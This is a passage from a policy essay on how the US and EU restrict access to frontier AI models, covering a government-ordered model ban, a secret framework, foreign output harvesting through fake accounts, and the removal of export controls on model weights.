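Critics objected mainly to how the department used the power. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the complaint that the government had created "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how it had done so. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026). The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration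 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

A secret standard is a poor way to get compliance. A developer can't prepare its model for a test it hasn't seen, and a foreign customer can't judge whether its service will still be available next month. A hospital group in Jakarta that lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks would have good reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model as a backup.

Determined foreigners can also get around the restriction. The House report cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models as training data for their own. To prevent that, an American developer has to identify who is behind each large account, which banks and cloud companies do imperfectly.

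Stopping foreigners from using a model is different from stopping the export of its weights. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS declined to enforce the rule and then, in November 2026, removed 4E091, the classification for weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

The removal changed little in practice. The Diffusion Rule would have let American companies copy weights to their data centres in close allies such as Finland and Japan without a licence, so the removal mainly helps companies that want to run their models in other countries. Most American developers also avoid giving such weights away for commercial reasons. The US government can still send a company an individual letter, as it did to Anthropic, but it no longer has a general rule specifying in advance which weights need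 a licence. A letter also comes too late if the company has already sent the weights to a foreign buyer, because exporting them is as irreversible as releasing them publicly.

None of these measures, European or American, can govern a Chinese company that runs a Chinese model on Huawei's chips for users in China. The company places nothing on the EU market, needs no foreign app store or bank, and uses no American account that the US government could close. The EU gains authority only if the results come to Europe. If a lender in Hamburg bought credit scores from such a system, the AI Act would cover both companies, and German officials could at least question the lender.
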